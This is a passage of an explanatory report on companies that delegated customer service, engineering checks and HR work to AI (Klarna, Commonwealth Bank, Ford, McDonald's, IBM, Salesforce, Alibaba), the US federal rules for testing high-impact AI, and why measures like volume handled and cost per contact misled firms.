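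Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna's headcount had fallen 22% to 3,500 by December 2024, mostly because the company didn't replace people who left. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. He wanted customers always to be able to reach a person.

The change that news reports treated as a retreat was small. Ivanova reports that the new scheme had two freelance agents at the time, and that a spokesperson called Klarna "very much still AI-first". Outside that scheme, the company was still not replacing people who left. PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers 'Human Connection' Amid AI Adoption* adds that Siemiatkowski later described hiring for customer-facing roles and relying less on outsourcing. On the earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Siemiatkowski said the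 assistant did the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. Those figures, now about a year old, suggest that Klarna kept the automation and restored a human option beside it.

Nearly all of this comes from Klarna, which was preparing to go public when it made its early claims. Siemiatkowski gave no figure for the drop in quality, so outsiders can't tell whether satisfaction fell after February 2024 or the first measurement, taken that month, missed the problem.

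### Commonwealth Bank's call centre

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system that answers phone calls. The bank's evidence was that the system had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week.

Even if that figure was right, it could hardly justify the cut. If a call takes ten minutes, including the notes afterwards, 2,000 calls take about 330 hours, the work of nine full-time employees. To free 45 people, each avoided call would have had to take about 50 minutes. The bank may have counted other savings, but it didn't publish any.

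The Finance Sector Union said that calls were in fact rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised and said that its assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors, and that the roles were therefore not redundant. The bank let the 45 employees choose whether to stay, move to another job in the bank or leave.

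The union had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the bank conceded the main point, which makes this the best-supported reversal among these cases. The reversal doesn't show that the AI answered calls badly, because a system can settle 2,000 calls a week while the total rises by 3,000 for other reasons, leaving staff busier. The bank could have separated the two effects by sending a random share of callers straight to staff and comparing the staff time needed per caller in each group.

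### Ford's engineers

Headlines in June 2026, including Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* and The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers*, described a much larger mistake than Ford's executives did.

Ford chose to rely on automated checks of design and assembly. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said the company had been relying "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers*. Ford seems to have based the decision on an assumption. Charles Poon, the vice president in charge of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements would be enough to get a high-quality product.

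Neither of them said that Ford had dismissed engineers because AI could do their work. The Next Web notes that Poon was vague about why experienced people had left. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the loss of expertise to a 2019 restructuring, which Ford said would make it more agile and less bureaucratic. The restructuring took place years before the current generation of AI.

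"Rehired" is also only partly right, since SupplyChainBrain reports that many of the 350 were former employees but others came from suppliers. It also reports that Ford took them on over the previous three years, so the hiring began around 2023. In a statement quoted by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, the company said it had added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Ford (2026) says it hired roughly 300 veteran engineers, and the promotions may account for the difference from 350.

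Ford measured the improvement mainly with JD Power's yearly survey of problems owners report in the first 90 days. JD Power (2026) ranked Ford highest among mass-market brands, up from tenth a year earlier, with 152 problems per 100 vehicles, 41 fewer than in 2025. Galhotra said the veterans were central to the turnaround. They run compulsory weekly design reviews and have reprogrammed some of the AI tools.

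The survey can't show how much of the gain came from the veteran hardware engineers. Ford also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations, merged its engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality teams, and set up a 40-person software quality team with more than 100,000 automated tests. Its biggest improvement was in infotainment, which Ford credits to better software, so the engineers probably contributed little to it. New cars also improved across the industry that year.

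Ninety days is too short to reveal many serious defects. By late June 2026, Ford had issued 51 recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles, more than twice as many as the next manufacturer, according to The Next Web. Galhotra calls recalls a lagging indicator, which is fair because many involve cars designed years ago. For the same reason, it will take years to learn whether the new design reviews prevent recalls.

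Ford also kept its AI. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants that check items such as hose and electrical connections and alert the operator to faults. The company stopped relying on automated checks without experienced people behind them.

### McDonald's drive-throughs

In 2021, McDonald's chief executive said that the AI order-taking system the company was testing in ten Chicago restaurants was about 85% accurate and that people had to step in on about a fifth of orders. McDonald's then used IBM's technology to expand the test to more than 100 restaurants, and ended it in 2024.

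Ivanova recounts that the errors that became famous included bacon on an ice cream and an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. Such errors are weak evidence, because a system that takes millions of orders will make some whatever its average accuracy. McDonald's published no full comparison with its staff, so outsiders can't say how far the system fell short. Running it as a test still made it easy to withdraw, because most of the chain's restaurants had never changed how they took orders, and those in the test still had employees on site who could take over the next day.

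### Automation that lasted

IBM decided in 2023 to slow hiring for back-office jobs that it expected AI to absorb. It already had an AI assistant, AskHR, which answers employees' questions and completes tasks such as writing employment letters. IBM says AskHR resolves 94% of routine requests without a person and helped cut the cost of human-resources operations by 40% over four years. In May 2025 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said AI had taken over the work of a few hundred human-resources employees, while total employment had grown because IBM hired more programmers and salespeople.

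The 94% figure counts requests that ended without a person getting involved, so an employee who gave up, or who accepted a wrong answer about parental leave, could count as a success. Employee satisfaction is a better measure of success, and IBM reports that it rose strongly after an early slump. But IBM sells similar systems to other companies, and no outsider has published an audit of these numbers. In early 2026 the company said that junior human-resources staff now step in where the chatbot falls short, so IBM still has people who know the work.

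Salesforce, which sells business software, put its own AI agents on its customer help site in late 2024. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. He said the agents had handled about 1.5 million conversations and that customers were about as satisfied as with human agents. The company explained that it had fewer support cases, had stopped replacing people who left, and had moved hundreds of employees into other roles.

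Salesforce sells these agents, so its claims are also advertising. The staffing figure is more informative than the satisfaction score, because a company that sells software by subscription would soon notice if the loss of thousands of support workers drove customers away. But the figure doesn't show how much of the drop in staff the AI caused, and a firm can let its support get worse for a year before customers cancel.

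The Chinese lender described earlier, whose AI matched people on small debts once salaries were counted, is better documented than either of these cases. Its automation probably lasted because the lender let the AI work alone only on debts where a shortfall cost little.

### Alibaba's next-day rollouts

Alibaba ran a randomised trial of each of its two customer service systems and launched each system for all workers the day after its trial ended. The trial of the tool that drafts suggestions ended on 19 February 2024, and the trial of the system that conducts chats under supervision ended on 31 August.

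It is unclear whether anyone analysed the results before the launch, because neither research team mentions an analysis in its timeline. Alibaba could have tracked chat lengths and customer ratings daily, but it could not have had the full count of customers who came back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues counted returns within seven days, so the count was still incomplete for chats in the last week, about two-fifths of the trial. Ni and colleagues counted returns within three days, so their count was incomplete for about a tenth of the February trial. The trials may have been a safety check, with a launch planned unless the early figures looked bad.

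The haste mattered more for the drafting tool. The February trial covered 5,940 agents, all with less than a year's service, but the launch covered every agent. In the trial, the best-rated fifth gave worse service with the tool. Experienced agents may well resemble that group, and nobody had tested the tool on them. Ni and colleagues (2026) advise against a uniform rollout and recommend one that takes account of agents' skill. The company could have reached that conclusion two years earlier from data it had collected.

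The supervised system was less risky because it took only a small share of chats and workers still answered the rest. Workers were also paid their fee for a chat during the trial whether or not the AI handled it. If the system had failed, Alibaba could have switched it off and lost little. Wang and colleagues warn that workers who only supervised would gradually lose their knowledge of customers' problems.

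Alibaba's employees co-wrote both papers, but the university researchers reported results that did not favour the company, including the lower ratings.

### Agencies that must test first

Unlike these companies, American federal agencies have a general rule requiring them to test AI before relying on it. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. The term covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit. A system is not exempt just because a person is involved in the decision.

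Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use, and plan how to reduce the risks. It must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, data and costs, and have someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system review it. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people affected a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public.

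Under the memorandum's testing rule, if a vendor won't give access to its model or data, the agency can either question the system and examine the answers or send test data to the vendor and receive the results. The second method shows the test to the vendor, which has the most to gain from a good score, so the agency should use each set of cases it sends only once and grade the answers itself. The memorandum also sets no pass mark, so an agency could meet the testing requirement with a system that does worse than its own staff.

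An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system if the officer finds in writing that following them would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and reconsider it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are small, short and registered with the officer, and if people can opt in or out where possible. An agency could prolong that exemption by repeatedly extending a pilot, though the officer has to certify it.

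Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not. Little is publicly known about whether they have complied. The main public evidence is the inventory of AI uses that each agency publishes yearly, and the 2025 inventories appeared before the deadline. Agencies also write these inventories themselves, and can report that they tested a system without giving its score, the number of cases or the staff's results on the same work. The previous memorandum, from 2024, imposed similar duties with a deadline of December 2024, but agencies obtained extensions for many systems before the current memorandum replaced it.

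### Measures that misled

The table compares the evidence each company cited with what that evidence left out.

| Organisation | Evidence it cited | What the evidence left out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Chats handled, time per chat, satisfaction | Whether the AI's chats were easier | Kept the AI, restored a human option |
| Commonwealth Bank | 2,000 fewer calls a week | How much work remained for staff | Restored 45 jobs within weeks |
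| Ford | An expectation about AI | What experienced engineers knew | Added 350 specialists over three years, kept the AI |
| McDonald's | Order accuracy in test restaurants | A published comparison with staff | Ended the test |
| IBM | Requests settled without a person | Whether the answers were right | Kept the AI |
| Salesforce | Conversations handled, satisfaction | How much of the drop in staffing AI caused | Kept the AI and a smaller staff |
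| Alibaba | Two randomised trials | Experienced agents, some repeat contacts | Gave both systems to all workers |

Volume handled is the most tempting of these measures, because it rises as soon as a firm sends its customers to the AI. Suppose 1,000 people contact the insurer's helpline. Half have simple questions that take staff four minutes each, and half have difficult ones that take 12, so staff work 8,000 minutes. The insurer then sends everyone to a chatbot first, and the chatbot answers the simple questions and passes the difficult ones to staff. The firm now records 1,500 contacts, because it counts the difficult ones twice, and the chatbot has handled 1,000 of them, or two-thirds. But staff still work 6,000 minutes, so the chatbot has saved only a quarter of their time.

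Cost per contact is just as misleading. If staff time costs $0.50 a minute and a chatbot conversation costs $0.10, the total cost falls from $4,000 to $3,100, or by about 23%. But the number of contacts rises from 1,000 to 1,500, so the cost per contact falls from $4.00 to $2.07, or by 48%. A manager who halved the staff because of either misleading figure would leave a third of the remaining work undone. The helpline would soon need overtime, much as the union described at Commonwealth Bank.

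The insurer can avoid both mistakes by measuring the total staff time and cost for each customer's problem, from the first contact until the customer stops coming back about it.

Competitive pressure helps explain why firms act on weak measures. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, where 64% said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value.

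### Signals that forced a change

None of the companies that changed course did so because its headline measure fell. At Commonwealth Bank, the remaining staff were visibly strained, but the bank acted only when a union and a tribunal case forced it to. Ford responded to defects and recalls. Rogelberg reports that recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. Klarna's chief executive cited quality but did not publish a measure of it.

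Some problems became apparent much sooner than others. The bank reversed its decision within weeks, because unanswered phones are obvious the same day. Klarna took about 15 months from its first announcement. Ford's problems took years to surface, since a design flaw can go unnoticed for a long time. Errors in insurance claims can also stay hidden, so the insurer can't wait for complaints and needs the monthly sample of expert-graded claims.

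It also helps to decide in advance what result would return the work to staff, because an executive who has publicly announced savings will find it hard to admit that a drop in quality is serious. The insurer could give the work back to staff if the lower end of the interval for the system's shortfall against them rises above 7 percentage points. It could resume the full review of claims earlier, when the estimated shortfall passes 7 points.

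### Having people to go back to

Commonwealth Bank could reverse its decision quickly because it announced the mistake while the 45 people were still available and could let them stay. Klarna needed only a modest number of people for work it already knew how to outsource, and McDonald's had never removed its cashiers.

Ford had the hardest task. Many of its veteran technicians had left before the company could use their knowledge to improve its AI tools, according to Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*. With them, Ford lost people who could have caught the faults or taught the systems to catch them. Its solution took three years and drew on suppliers, promotions and former employees. A smaller firm, or one in an industry where everyone had automated at once, might have found nobody to hire.

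How a firm shrinks therefore matters as well as how much. Klarna reduced its headcount mostly by not replacing people who left. This avoids layoffs, but the company doesn't choose which skills it loses, and the people with the best offers elsewhere may go first. A firm that plans its reductions can keep a few people who know each part of the work and have them write down the unusual cases before anyone leaves.

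The insurer can estimate whether it is worth keeping its clerks for three extra months. Clerks for 1,000 claims a month cost $30,000 a month, so keeping them would cost $90,000. Suppose the firm discovers within those three months that the system is right only 57% of the time. If the clerks are still there, they can take the work back in a month. If they have gone, hiring and training replacements takes six months, and the firm loses $124,000 in each of the five additional months, or $620,000 in total. Keeping the clerks is worth the cost if the chance of such a failure is above about 15%. If they can do other work worth two-thirds of their pay in the meantime, the cost falls to $30,000 and the break-even chance to about 5%.

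A held-out test would reveal a success rate that low before the firm delegated anything, so keeping the clerks mainly protects against later failures, such as a model update that makes the system worse or a new kind of claim. To reverse the delegation, the firm also needs its own copy of the records, software that people can still use, and a contract that lets it stop paying the vendor.

### Which cases make the news

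Reversals of automation are more likely to make the news than successes. A company whose automation works has little reason to publicize it, and the story isn't very interesting, whereas a company that dismisses people and then asks them back can make international headlines. Suppose 1,000 firms automate some work and 100 of them reverse the decision. If reporters cover half of the reversals and one in 50 of the successes, readers will see 50 stories about reversals and 18 about successes. Almost three-quarters of the stories will be about reversals, although only a tenth of the firms reversed their decision.

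Some headlines also describe partial changes as full reversals, as with Klarna and Ford. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski had to clarify the Bloomberg interview less than two weeks later.

Publicized successes are skewed too, since many come from companies such as IBM and Salesforce that want to sell the product they report on. Undetected failures are also missing. A firm that overpays claims for years without auditing them will appear in neither the reported successes nor the reported failures. These cases can show how delegation goes wrong and what makes recovery possible, but not how often it goes wrong.
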